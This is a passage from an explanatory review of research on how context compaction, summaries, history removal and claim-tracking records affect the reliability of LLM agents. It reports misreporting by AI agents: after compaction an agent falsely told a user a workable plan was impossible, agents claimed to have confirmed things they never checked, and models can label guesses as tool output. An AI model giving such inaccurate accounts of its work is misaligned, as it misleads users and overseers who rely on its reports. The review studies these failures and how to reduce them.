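Woolford and Suzuki studied one real session in which an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had worked out, in its reasoning, how to clean up text that a user copies with the mouse. After its first compaction, the agent told the user that this approach was impossible. The researchers reran the session from just before the compaction. With no compaction, the agent followed its original plan in all 15 runs. It did so in 24 of 35 runs with TC, 13 of 35 with Pi's summary and 12 of 35 with pi-vcc.

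Pi's summaries added a false verdict rather than dropping a doubt. The model that wrote them could not see the agent's reasoning, and 26 of the 35 stated flatly that the plan could not work, although the agent had already found that it could. Some agents then mistook this verdict for their own finding. One wrote, "I confirmed earlier there's no public API," though it had not. It is unclear whether the false verdict made runs fail, since several agents soon overturned it.

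A stronger model did no better with Pi's summaries. GPT-6.1 Terra described the earlier work as a finished investigation in all 20 of its summaries, and none of those runs followed the plan. With a version of TC that could not retrieve reasoning, 14 of 20 runs followed it.

Whether marking statements as earlier claims helps is less clear. When Woolford and Suzuki removed TC's explanatory messages, the agent still followed the plan in 20 of 35 runs, compared with 24 with the messages, a difference that could be due to chance. They think most of TC's benefit comes instead from keeping everything the agent wrote to the user word for word. But the messages did change what the agent looked up. Eight of its 37 searches were about earlier designs or decisions when the messages were included, compared with none of 37 when they were removed.

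### The weight of the evidence

A summary can keep every source and hedge and still change how firmly a model holds a conclusion. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coin tosses, where the right answer is easy to calculate. If a coin of unknown bias has landed heads k times in n tosses, and every bias was equally likely at the start, then:

P(next toss is heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

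One head in two tosses and 32 heads in 64 both give an estimate of 50%, but the second estimate has more evidence behind it. If 16 more tosses include 12 heads, then under a uniform prior the first estimate should rise to 14/20, or 70%, and the second only to 45/82, or about 55%.

Li and colleagues call this the weight of a belief and measure it by how many new observations the belief is worth:

w = m × a / S

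Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S is how strongly the new tosses affect it. For an ideal reasoner with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, a is 64/82 and S is 16/82, so w is 64.

Nine open-weight models received either a full list of 64 coin tosses or a one-sentence summary giving the number of heads and tails. The order of the tosses is irrelevant, so the summary contains all the evidence that matters. Yet the models treated the list as if it contained 20 to 53 observations and the summary as if it contained 9 to 151, depending on the model and the question. Models with up to 397 billion parameters came no closer to 64 than models with 8 billion. Starting from nearly the same estimate, four of the six smaller models changed their minds more readily after reading the summary, while Qwen3.8-27B did so more readily after reading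 the list.

When three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote out the old counts and added the new ones. They then gave the 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. If a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong count.

Among current frontier models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight close to 64, although Opus 5.5 always reasons first. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list, so it would abandon a conclusion more easily after compaction than before.

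These summaries included the counts, but in another condition the context gave only a source's estimate of the probability and how often that source had been right. In one version of this test, Llama 3.1 8B didn't revise the estimate after 16 new tosses, and five other models gave the estimate as much weight as 11 to 288 observations, depending on the model.

Suppose the model in the grant example finds that the funder accepted equipment costs in 48 of 64 past projects, and compaction shortens this to "the funder usually accepts equipment costs". If the user then mentions three recent refusals, the model can't tell whether "usually" is based on 64 projects or four. Li and colleagues recommend that compaction preserve the weight of a belief, but they add that stating the count is enough only if the model also calculates with it.

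## Removing, isolating or rechecking the earlier turns

Software can leave out a model's earlier turns, have the model recheck them, or give it only what it needs for the next step. The developer then doesn't have to rely on the model to weigh those turns correctly. These methods are easy to apply because they don't require labels on individual claims. But without labels, the software may discard the ten-page limit, which the model looked up, along with the 60,000-euro cap, which it guessed.

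### Leaving out the model's replies

Huang and colleagues tested removing earlier turns from 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges, on subjects such as coding, business and creative writing. GPT-5.2 and three small open-weight models, one each from the Qwen3, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, answered every user message after the first, once with each of five versions of the history. The table shows what each version would do to the grant conversation if the software had already cleared the old tool results.

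| Version | What the model sees besides the new message | Effect on the grant conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | Every earlier message | Keeps everything, including the guessed cap |
| Summaries | The user's messages, and one sentence for each reply | Keeps the deadline, but keeps the cap and page limit only if a summary mentions them |
| Last exchange | The previous user message and the reply to it | Loses any claim that this exchange does not repeat |
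| Replies omitted | The user's messages, with a placeholder for each reply | Keeps the deadline, but loses both the cap and the page limit |
| No history | Nothing | Loses everything |

GPT-5 compared each reply with the one based on the full history and chose the better one on quality and on keeping to the topic. One of the researchers repeated 80 of the quality comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on 74.

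When given either a summary or only the last exchange instead of the full history, three of the four models wrote replies of roughly equal or better quality, and all four kept to the topic about as well or better. Both methods used about an eighth of the context, and summaries also made the replies about 25% shorter. With the full history, models tended to repeat earlier material. In one conversation about a training method for neural networks, the model mostly answered the user's previous question again.

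Omitting all the replies lowered quality modestly. Only one model came close to its full-history results on quality, and two came close on staying on topic. Every model did clearly worse with no history at all.

Other models had written the earlier replies in this comparison, which came from the original conversations. When the researchers gave each model its own earlier replies instead, omitting them did less harm, and DeepSeek and gpt-oss did better without them.

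Models can manage with so little history partly because many messages don't depend on it. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of the later user messages as new requests that made sense on their own. Another 30.5% gave specific feedback, such as asking for Python instead of Java, and a model can often act on this by starting again from the user's messages. The remaining 33.1% referred back to earlier turns without giving specific feedback. A model can't answer some of these without an earlier reply. For example, one user had asked for references and then wrote, "The second one is not working." The model needs the list to identify that reference, but not the rest of the history.

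These results apply better to ordinary chats than to long projects. In a conversation of sixty messages, more of the work may depend on something in the third message. GPT-5 also judged which reply was better overall, so a reply could win even if it left out a checked figure.

### Errors that removal prevents

Huang and colleagues use the term "context pollution" for errors and habits that a model carries over from its earlier replies. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, found it in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In 39 replies, GPT-5.2 followed an earlier reply instead of the user's new instruction. It reused faulty or unsuitable code in 30 and repeated a false fact in 27.

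When GPT-5.2 adapted clustering code from UMAP to t-SNE, it carried over a distance measure that the t-SNE software could not use. In a conversation about novels with child narrators, Qwen3 wrongly included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* among them, then copied both into the abstract of a research paper. Without its earlier reply, it wrote an abstract that included neither.

The researchers also replaced the earlier replies with random text of the same length, and all 96 of these problems disappeared. This suggests that the content of the replies, not the length of the context, caused them. But random text contains no earlier code or facts to carry over, and some of them might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway.

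Omitting the model's earlier replies also recovered part of the lost accuracy on 103 of the mathematics problems that Laban and colleagues had split into pieces. The replies, or the length they add, therefore explain some of the loss.

In the grant conversation, removing the model's earlier turns would help most with the claim about equipment. Without the model's "You're right, equipment is an eligible cost", the context contains only the user's "I'm fairly sure it does", which shows that the claim came from the user and that the user wasn't certain. Removal would help less with the cap, because the 60,000 came from the model's memory and the model may recall the same figure again. The model would also have to look up the page limit again.

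### Choosing when to remove

Since some messages need the earlier replies and others don't, Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide each time. It estimates the chance that the judge would prefer a reply based on the full history, using features such as the length of the conversation and the content of the new message. The software keeps the earlier replies if:

P(full history wins) − λ × (length of the earlier replies / average length) ≥ τ

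λ sets how heavily length counts against keeping the replies, and τ is the score needed to keep them. With GPT-5.2, this method retained over 99% of the performance of always using the full history, with 87% of the tokens.

The saving is small, and the classifier predicts the judge's preference only weakly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, was 0.61 out of 1. The classifier also doesn't check for errors. If the user asks how to divide "the cap you mentioned", it may keep the reply with the wrong figure because the question depends on that reply.

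### Errors a model misses in its own words

Rechecking keeps the history and gives the model a chance to correct it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models take that chance by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained both a question and a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the wrong answer was the beginning of the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as:

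blind spot = 1 − P(right final answer, error in the model's turn) / P(right final answer, error in the user's turn)

On trivial questions like this one, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message, but only 42.7% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.427/0.997, or about 57%. A lack of knowledge can't explain the difference, because the model corrected the same errors when the user made them.

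Across 14 open-weight models that don't reason before answering, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The tests included trivial questions and longer mathematics problems.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 56.7% to 90.2%, close to the 90.8% scored by DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model built on it. Some reasoning models had a small blind spot, and others had a negative one, meaning they corrected their own errors slightly more often than the user's.

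Tsui attributes the difference to training data. The typical answer in ordinary training collections contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a correction. In two large collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two collections reduced the model's blind spot by 76%.

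The 64.5% figure does not show how often chat models fail to correct themselves in practice. Tsui planted the errors and had the models continue an unfinished reply, whereas in a chat the earlier turn is complete and a new user message follows it. Tsui also took errors that models had made on their own and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of these, and may not have known enough to correct the rest.

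Adding "Wait" takes almost no effort, but in these tests it always followed an error. A developer who adds it to a real conversation doesn't know which answers are wrong, and repeatedly asking Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" made it less accurate. In the grant conversation, "Wait" might help the model detect an error in its division. But it provides no evidence about the cap and might make the model less certain of the page limit for no reason.

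### Review in a fresh session

If models correct errors more readily when someone else seems to have made them, a model might review its work better in a new session. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts by Claude Opus 4.6. Each contained five planted errors, and the same model reviewed them under four conditions:

| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Reported problems that were planted errors | F1 |
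|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The finished piece | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session | The full history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The finished piece and the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Second review in the same session | The full history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a fresh session was clearly better than a second review in the same session, but its advantage over a single review in the same session could easily be due to chance. All four kinds of review missed more than 70% of the planted errors.

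In the first version of the paper, Song claimed that the fresh session beat all three alternatives. Song later found that one run of the single same-session review had no reliable record. An agent had transcribed its results, and 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. Unable to confirm that they came from real reviews, Song excluded the run. With it included, all three advantages would have been statistically significant.

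Language also complicates the comparison. The pieces were in Korean, and the model reviewed them in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. The model may reason better in English, but the scoring program compared its findings with a Korean answer key, which may have lowered the scores of the English reviews.

Song also used fresh sessions to review a draft of the paper. The first found 15 errors but missed wrong or invented author details in 7 of the 15 references. A later session focused on the references found them. A fresh session removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model has no more evidence about a fact unless it looks for some.

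In the grant application, a fresh reviewer might notice that one partner gets 20,000 euros in the text and 25,000 in the budget table. But if the shares add up to 60,000, the cap will look right unless the reviewer opens the funder's page. The reviewer also can't see that a lookup supports the page limit or that the user asked for an unusual division of the work, so they may recommend changing things that are correct.

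Song estimates that the review takes about 5,000 tokens, compared with 50,000 or more in a typical working session. Someone must also sort through the findings, since about two-thirds of the problems that the fresh session reported were not planted errors. Some of these may still have been real problems.

### One step at a time

A developer can also split a long task into steps and run each in a separate call that gives the model only the current state of the work. Mistakes in earlier steps then can't raise the error rate in later ones through the context. In the running-sum test, using thinking mode and showing the model only recent turns limited the same effect.

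Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested models on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which *n* red and *n* blue pieces must swap sides in (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt gave the winning strategy, so the models only had to carry it out. Isolating each step in its own call generally worked better than generating the whole solution in one reply. But if a model makes a mistake in one call, it receives the wrong position in the next and has no way to discover the error. Pushkin and Abbé call this the no-recovery bottleneck.

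Asking the model several times and taking the most common answer helps with random slips, but on this puzzle the errors were concentrated on a few hard steps. OpenAI's o4-mini often dropped a piece when copying a long row of identical pieces. On some steps it was wrong more than half the time, and there additional votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

LEAD combines isolated steps with short sequences:

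1. The model predicts the next step several times in separate calls. If all the answers agree, the software accepts the step.
2. If they disagree, the model predicts eight steps at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it.
3. The software discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made.
4. The remaining sequences vote on the next step until one answer leads by three votes.

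This helps because a step can be easier in the middle of a sequence than at the beginning. GPT-5.2 got one hard step right half the time when it started there, and every time when it started two steps earlier. Correct steps in the context can therefore improve later ones, and complete isolation loses that benefit. The table shows o4-mini's success rates and the approximate cost of the longest puzzle:

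| Method | n = 11 | n = 12 | n = 13 | Tokens at n = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated steps | 14% | 0% | 0% | 460,000 |
| Isolated steps with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% | 1.5 million |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% | 7.0 million |

At n = 13, LEAD used about 15 times as many tokens as plain isolation.

In this puzzle, the position of the pieces contains everything the next step needs. A conversation has no equivalent, so someone has to decide what to pass on. If the software gives a separate call only "cap 60,000, three partners, equal shares", the model can do the division without distraction from the rest of the conversation, but it can't tell that the cap was a guess.

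LEAD would not correct the cap either. It reduces errors before the software accepts a step, but it doesn't reverse a step afterwards. If the software had already accepted the 60,000 as a step and a new sequence gave 45,000, it would discard the new sequence as a contradiction.

### Finding the turn that went wrong

Restarting a failed conversation removes the mistake along with everything else. In October, *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) introduced Loci, a method that tries to remove only the mistake. It looks for points where the assistant misunderstood what the user wanted. For example, if a user asks for a flight "not before 6 p.m." and the assistant records "before 6 p.m.", every flight it then suggests is wrong.

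The search begins when the user rejects a proposal. Loci considers everything the user might want and calculates the probability that each recorded interpretation is wrong:

cᵢ = Σ b(x) × [1 − ℓᵢ(x)], summed over every possible intent x

Here b(x) is the probability that the user wants x, given the recorded interpretations and the rejection. The term ℓᵢ(x) is 1 if interpretation i allows x and 0 if it rules x out.

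Suppose the model drafts a grant budget based on three independent interpretations. It assigns a 95% probability to the project lasting two years, 95% to the user wanting to include equipment, and 60% to the user wanting equal shares. The chance that all three are right is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6, or about 54%. The user then rejects the budget. Assuming nothing else caused the rejection, at least one interpretation is wrong. The probability that the equal-shares interpretation is wrong rises from 40% to 0.40/0.46, or about 87%. For each of the others, it rises from 5% to about 11%.

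Loci then keeps an interpretation with a low score, asks the user to confirm one with a medium score, and removes one with a high score without asking. Removing an interpretation avoids a question now but may lead to more questions later if it was right.

Morosini and colleagues tested this with guessing games in which the assistant asks yes-or-no questions to identify something. In the free-form version, Llama 3.1 8B played both sides and the misunderstandings arose naturally. In another version, the researchers planted misunderstandings in a game with 200 species of bird. The table shows the average number of further questions, checks and wrong guesses after the first failure:

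| Repair | Free-form games | Bird game |
|---|---|---|
| Start again | 41.8 | 428.4 |
| Check interpretations, latest first | 20.2 | 25.8 |
| Loci, always removing | 11.1 | 217.0 |
| Loci, always checking | 12.0 | 21.9 |
| Loci, choosing between them | 8.1 | 20.5 |

In the free-form games, the full method needed 46% to 79% fewer interactions than the best alternative to Loci, depending on the subject. Removing correct information can greatly increase the number of interactions. In the bird game, always removing took about ten times as many as always checking. In a test based on booking dialogues, however, always removing took the fewest interactions, probably because a single question could recover a lost detail.

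The researchers also had Llama pick out its own likely misunderstandings. Loci needed 41.1% fewer interactions on average than Llama did, even though Llama had produced the interpretations. The researchers suggest that the original misunderstanding may also distort the model's diagnosis.

Loci needs a list of possible intents that includes the right one, and it assumes that the user's goal doesn't change. If the user rejects the equal shares, Loci could help by rechecking the assumption that the shares are equal while keeping the deadline. It would not find the wrong cap, because a user who doesn't know the real cap has no reason to reject the budget, so the search would never begin.

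The result in the budget example also depends on the model assigning less confidence to the equal shares than to the other two interpretations. That would be reasonable if the user had stated the other two and the model had assumed equal shares, but the software would need to distinguish stated interpretations from assumed ones. In the free-form games, Morosini and colleagues gave every interpretation the same 90% reliability.

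## Recording a source and a status for each claim

Loci would work better with a record of which interpretations the user stated and which the model assumed. A claim record, stored outside the conversation so that compaction can't remove it, keeps this kind of information for every claim.

### What a claim record contains

The table shows the six fields of a claim record. The last column gives the entries for the partners' shares in the grant example, before anyone has opened the funder's page.

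| Field | What it contains | Entry for the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Text | The claim, in words that make sense on their own | Each of the three partners gets 20,000 euros |
| Provenance | The user, a document, a tool, or the model's memory or inference | The model's inference |
| Evidence | Passages or tool results for and against the claim, with their locations | None |
| Status | What the evidence shows | Unchecked |
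| Time checked | The date of the last check and the version of the source | Never |
| Dependencies | Other claims that this one needs | The 60,000 cap, three partners, equal shares |

"The cap is 60,000" would be a poor text field, because the cap could be per project or per partner, and could apply to this year's call or last year's. The text should also include any doubt about the claim, even though the status field covers it. In Kwon's tests, labelled fields survived compression better, but agents gave more weight to a doubt in the sentence itself.

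Evidence comes from outside the model, while a dependency is another claim in the records. The shares have no evidence of their own, so they cannot be more certain than the claims they depend on.

The status field has to allow for sources that disagree. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026), a mathematical account of when an AI system may rely on a message, treats support for a claim and support for its negation as separate questions, so a claim can have either, both, or neither. If the funder's page gives a cap of 45,000 and its printed guide gives 60,000, the record can keep both sources. If a claim has no evidence for or against it, the time field shows whether somebody looked and found nothing or nobody has looked yet.

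### Updating the records

When the model opens the funder's page, the software updates the records in four steps:

1. **Extract.** A model lists the claims in the new text. One is that the funder pays at most 45,000 euros per project in this year's call.
2. **Link.** The software finds existing records on the same subject and attaches the passage to them. The passage is evidence for the 45,000 cap and against the 60,000 cap.
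3. **Check.** The software or a model compares each claim with the passage and confirms that the page is for this year's call. The new cap becomes "supported" and the old one "contradicted".
4. **Propagate.** The software follows the dependencies from the old cap to the shares and marks them for recalculation. The model divides 45,000 by three, and the software stores the new figure of 15,000 with its own dependencies.

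| Claim | Before the page | After the page |
|---|---|---|
| The cap is 60,000 euros | Unchecked | Contradicted |
| The cap is 45,000 euros | No record | Supported |
| Each partner gets 20,000 euros | Unchecked | Reopened, then replaced by 15,000 |
| The limit is ten pages | Supported by the lookup | Unchanged |
| The deadline is 14 March | Unchecked | Unchanged, unless the page gives a date |

The 15,000 figure doesn't have the same status as the new cap, because it still depends on the assumption of equal shares. The change may also affect how the partners planned to spend their shares. For example, a partner's plan to spend 9,000 euros on laptops and 11,000 on travel would no longer fit.

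### Truth maintenance

The last step is much older than chat models. Doyle (1979), in *A Truth Maintenance System*, described a program that stores the reasons for another program's beliefs so that it can withdraw a belief when its reasons fail. McAllester (1990), in *Truth Maintenance*, a review of such systems, describes Doyle's as a module independent of the program that draws the conclusions.

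Every belief is either IN, meaning the program currently accepts it, or OUT. A belief may be OUT only because it lacks a valid reason, so OUT does not mean false. A reason, which Doyle calls a justification, has an in-list and an out-list. It is valid when everything on the in-list is IN and everything on the out-list is OUT.

The out-list lets the program record an assumption. For the grant, the justification for equal shares could have "there are three partners" on its in-list and "the user wants a different division" on its out-list. The program accepts equal shares until the user asks for something else. The statement on the out-list then comes IN, the justification fails, and equal shares goes OUT without anyone deleting it.

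The lecture slide *Truth-Maintenance Procedure* lists the steps a program takes after it receives a new justification for a belief. If the justification could affect other beliefs, the program collects that belief and everything that depends on it, then looks for a valid justification for each. It marks a belief OUT if it finds none, and passes any change on to the beliefs that depend on it. In the grant example, the program would check the cap, the shares and the spending plans, but not the page limit, which doesn't depend on the cap.

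A justification doesn't count if it depends on the belief it is meant to support. Suppose the model's output justifies the eligibility of equipment by citing laptops in the budget, but the laptops are there because of the model's earlier claim that equipment was eligible. Neither claim has any outside support, so both are marked OUT.

The stored reasons also help when beliefs conflict. Doyle (1977), in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*, uses them to find the assumptions behind any belief. If the shares add up to 60,000 and the cap is 45,000, the program can trace the conflict to the old cap and the equal division, so it doesn't need to try changing the deadline.

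In Doyle's system, the program that draws the conclusions also supplies their justifications. A chat model rarely states its reasons in such a form. It may write "20,000 each" in a budget table without mentioning the cap, and a person or program then has to work out the link. Withdrawing claims is mechanical once the links are right, so the main difficulty for chat models is finding the links.

### What a citation shows

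Linking a claim to a source doesn't establish that the source supports it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works on tracing what agents do, separate several relations that a single citation can hide. Applied to the funder's page, they are:

| Relation | Example |
|---|---|
| A citation is present | The model names the page as its source for a cap of 60,000 |
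| The source is relevant | The page is about funding limits in this programme |
| The source supports the claim | The claim is 45,000, and the page gives 45,000 |
| The source contradicts the claim | The claim is 60,000, and the page gives 45,000 |
| The answer omits the source | The page is in the context, but the answer leaves out what it says about the cap |

A reply can cite a relevant page for a claim that the page contradicts, as in the first example. A program that only checks that a citation is present would pass that reply.

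The survey also distinguishes support from influence. A false memory can cause an agent's action without justifying it. In the grant example, a good log might show that the 60,000 cap led to the 20,000 shares, but that would not make either figure right.

How much to trust a link depends partly on where it came from. The software that runs the agent can record that the model opened a page, and anyone can confirm this from the log. A person or another model has to judge whether the page supports a claim. The survey ranks links that the agent reports itself, such as its citations, as the weakest. More detailed logging doesn't remove the need for judgement, because a log only records events.

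### Checking claims against tool output

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) relies as far as possible on links that software can record. When an agent calls a tool, the software that runs the tool writes a receipt with the tool's name, the number of results and some key facts from the output. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model doesn't have, so the model can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never took place.

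The model writes its reply and labels each claim with one of six kinds of source, which Basu adapts from the Nyāya school of Indian philosophy. The software then checks the claims before the user sees the reply:

| Kind of source | What the software checks |
|---|---|
| Direct tool output | The figures match the receipt |
| Inference from tool output | The facts behind the inference are in the receipt |
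| Comparison or analogy | The comparison is valid |
| An outside source | The agent fetched that source |
| Absence, such as "no results" | The tool returned nothing |
| No evidence | Nothing, so the software flags the claim |

In the grant example, the software would accept the page limit as direct tool output and flag the 60,000 cap. Shares of 15,000 would count as an inference. The software would confirm that 45,000 is in the receipt but wouldn't check the division, because Basu's system doesn't verify reasoning.

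Basu tested the system on 1,800 invented scenarios in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. Basu reports that the system caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean scenarios, while the best alternative caught 68% of the errors. The true detection rate may be slightly lower, because the test contained equal numbers of six kinds of error and the rates for the six kinds average 87%. Those rates range from 78.4% for invented sources to 94.2% for invented tool calls.

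Claims in the highest trust category were correct 98.7% of the time. Claims with no tool evidence were still correct 71.2% of the time, so a flag on one is a reason to check it rather than delete it.

These figures measure how well the system audits a reply. Basu didn't test whether the model gave better answers afterwards, or whether it remembered ten messages later that the software had flagged the cap. The system would also pass a number that the agent copied correctly from last year's page, because it compares claims with tool output but doesn't check the output itself.

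### Carrying a change through stored claims

A receipt check happens once, when the model makes the claim. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced StateGraph in November, a memory system that also handles later changes. It stores something close to a full record for each claim, with its evidence, the period and conditions in which it applies, a confidence level, and one of five statuses (current, stale, uncertain, historical or needing recalculation). For example, if 60,000 was last year's cap, the claim can stay in memory as historical.

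StateGraph follows Doyle's approach to withdrawing claims but has to find the dependencies itself. It first picks out pairs of claims that may be linked, such as claims about the same task or claims joined by "because" or "so we can". It then uses a model to judge whether the second claim would still hold if the first one failed and everything else stayed the same. The link is strict if the second claim would fail, and weak if the first claim supports the second but isn't necessary for it.

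| Link | Other support | What StateGraph does | Example from the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | None | Withdraws the claim or marks it for recalculation | The 20,000 shares, when the cap changes |
| Strict | Some | Keeps the claim on its other support | The page limit, when the lookup proves to be for another programme but the funder's page also gives ten pages |
| Weak | None | Marks the claim as uncertain | A plan for a public event, chosen partly because the budget looked large |
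| None | Not relevant | Leaves the claim alone | The deadline, when the cap changes |

Wang and colleagues wrote 50 test cases in which one change affects other claims, some of them three or more steps away. In the grant example, the shares are one step from the cap, and a partner's spending plan is two steps away. The table gives F1 scores for finding the claims to withdraw. CUPMem is the strongest competing memory system, and the researchers tested their own version of it. "Full history" means giving the model the entire history without a special memory system.

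| Steps from the change | StateGraph | CUPMem | Full history |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 82.7% | 75.8% | 72.5% |
| Two | 79.3% | 62.9% | 57.8% |
| Three or more | 75.1% | 49.1% | 42.6% |

StateGraph's advantage is largest where the new information is furthest from the claim it affects. Without the question about what would still hold, the rate of wrongly withdrawn claims rose from 5.2% to 19.0%. When the researchers made StateGraph withdraw every claim it could reach by following the links, the rate was 25.0%. Park and colleagues found the same fault in models that gave up a right answer after losing one of two good reasons for it.

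The evidence is still limited, because each row of the table rests on 10 or 15 cases written by the system's designers, who ran no significance tests. StateGraph was also much worse at finding dependencies between claims than at withdrawing claims. Its first step found only 62.5% of the true dependencies. Wang and colleagues explain that missing many of these does not lower the withdrawal score, because they lead to claims that should stay as they are.

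Better record-keeping did little to improve answers. On one existing test that asks questions about long conversations, StateGraph scored 52.0% and CUPMem scored 51.7%. On another, StateGraph scored 53.9% and Mem0, another memory system, scored 51.3%. On a third test, StateGraph scored 36.6%, below A-MEM's 43.1%. The researchers had also planned to report whether agents took better actions, but their records were too incomplete to reconstruct the results.

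### Passing records from one agent to the next

When several agents work in sequence, each may see only what the previous one wrote. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (November 2026), Cao and Dou tested whether a claim record is preserved across these handovers. They took claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as neither supported nor refuted and passed each through five small open-weight models. Each model had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, but none received new evidence.

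In one version, each model received only the previous model's text. In the other, it received a record of the claim and its support status, source, evidence and history, and had to return the same fields. The table shows how many claims still had their original meaning after the fifth model.

| Chain | Text only | With a record |
|---|---|---|
| The same model five times | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Five different models | 31.3% | 95.7% |

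The records also nearly eliminated invented details. In the mixed chain, the share of unsupported additions in the final text fell from 59% to 3%.

The information about sources may not have caused the improvement. The record gave each model a separate field for the claim, which made the claim easy to copy unchanged, while the text-only version encouraged rewriting. Testing a record with a claim field but no source or status would separate the two explanations, but Cao and Dou leave such comparisons to later work.

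The records survived less well than the claims. In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral 7B, returned complete provenance in only 64.6% of cases. The fifth model scored 99.9%, but Cao and Dou compared each output with the record that the model had received, so the score doesn't account for what earlier models had lost.

The experiment didn't make the claims more accurate. A false claim would be preserved as well as a true one, with the advantage that it would still be marked "not enough information". In the grant example, the agent that writes the budget would receive the 60,000 cap marked as unchecked. Cao and Dou didn't test whether an agent would then budget differently.

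### Records for reviewing the work

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, August 2026) presents a tool for people who have to check what an agent did. LEDGER runs beside a coding agent and copies its messages, commands and results. A model then groups these events and connects them with labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from the agent's final claim and follow the links back to the file or test behind it.

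In one of two case studies, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library. After a test passed, the agent noticed a case the function didn't handle, fixed it and tested again. Its final message mentioned one passing run. LEDGER's graph showed which test had covered which behaviour, so a reviewer could see how much evidence supported the claim of success.

Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster. They warn that although the events in the graph are exact copies, the groups and links that the model builds on top of them are its interpretation and may be wrong. The interface therefore lets the reviewer open the original events behind every link.

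Confidence Reasoning Graphs, or CRGs, estimate whether an agent succeeded once its run is over. King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, published in October, start from the claim that the agent completed its task. A model splits this into smaller claims that must all be true, attaches evidence from the log, and labels each piece of evidence according to whether it supports the claim, undermines it or leaves it unverified. It then estimates a probability for each of the smallest claims, and the software multiplies them:

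P(success) ≈ c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

Suppose a grant application has an estimated 90% chance of including every required part, a 95% chance of fitting the page limit, and a 60% chance of keeping the budget within the cap. The estimated chance that it meets all three requirements is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.60, or about 51%.

Multiplying the claims' probabilities assumes that the claims are independent given the log, which is false when they share a premise. For example, if the shares and the total are each right exactly when the cap is right, and the cap has a 60% chance of being right, then the chance that both are right is 60%, not the 36% that multiplying gives.

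King and colleagues tested CRGs on software repair, business workflows and tasks that require special skills. With Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, the average gap between confidence and success rate was 0.09 to 0.13. The gap was 0.18 to 0.49 when they asked the same model directly how confident it was. CRGs were not consistently better at telling successes from failures. On software repair, they scored 0.57, compared with 0.66 for asking directly, where guessing would score 0.5.

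The labels helped little on their own. When the model saw the finished graph of claims and evidence but gave one overall estimate, the gap was 0.35, compared with 0.38 without a graph. The gap fell to 0.10 only when the model judged each small claim separately and the software combined the results. Neither method changed the work that the agent had already done.

| Design | When it works | Who writes the labels | What the tests measured |
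|---|---|---|---|
| Tool receipts | During a dialogue, after each reply | The model labels its claims, and software compares them with the log | Detection of planted errors |
| StateGraph | During a dialogue, when new information arrives | A model | Which claims it withdrew, and answers to questions |
| Cao and Dou's records | During a run, at each handover | The software supplies them, and each model copies them | Whether claims and their provenance survived |
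| LEDGER | It builds the graph during the session, for a person to review | Software copies the events, and a model links them | Nothing beyond two case studies |
| CRGs | After the run | A model | Accuracy of confidence estimates |

Of these designs, only Cao and Dou's records and StateGraph put a claim's status into the context of the model that writes the next text. Basu's trust labels go to the user. LEDGER and CRGs can show a person that the budget has a problem, but someone then has to report it to the agent.

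### Missing claims and wrong labels

Records help only with the claims they contain. In the grant example, the model may assume equal shares without saying so. If the software doesn't extract this assumption, the shares stay equal even after the user explains that one partner will do most of the work. Users might also trust a tidy list of claims more than a transcript and overlook what is missing.

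Splitting sentences into claims can introduce errors. Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) describe *ProvenanceTrace*, a system that links each claim in an answer to evidence. They give the example of a sentence about a company's revenue and net income in one quarter. That sentence has to be split into two claims, and both must include the quarter. A second step in the system compares each extracted claim with the original sentence, but they haven't yet measured how often the extraction is right.

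A more basic objection is that the model that makes an error may also label it. In Basu's tests, models included the required labels in only 85% to 92% of replies. A model can also label a guess as tool output. StateGraph uses one model to propose links, test them and look for other support, so a single misunderstanding can affect all three steps.

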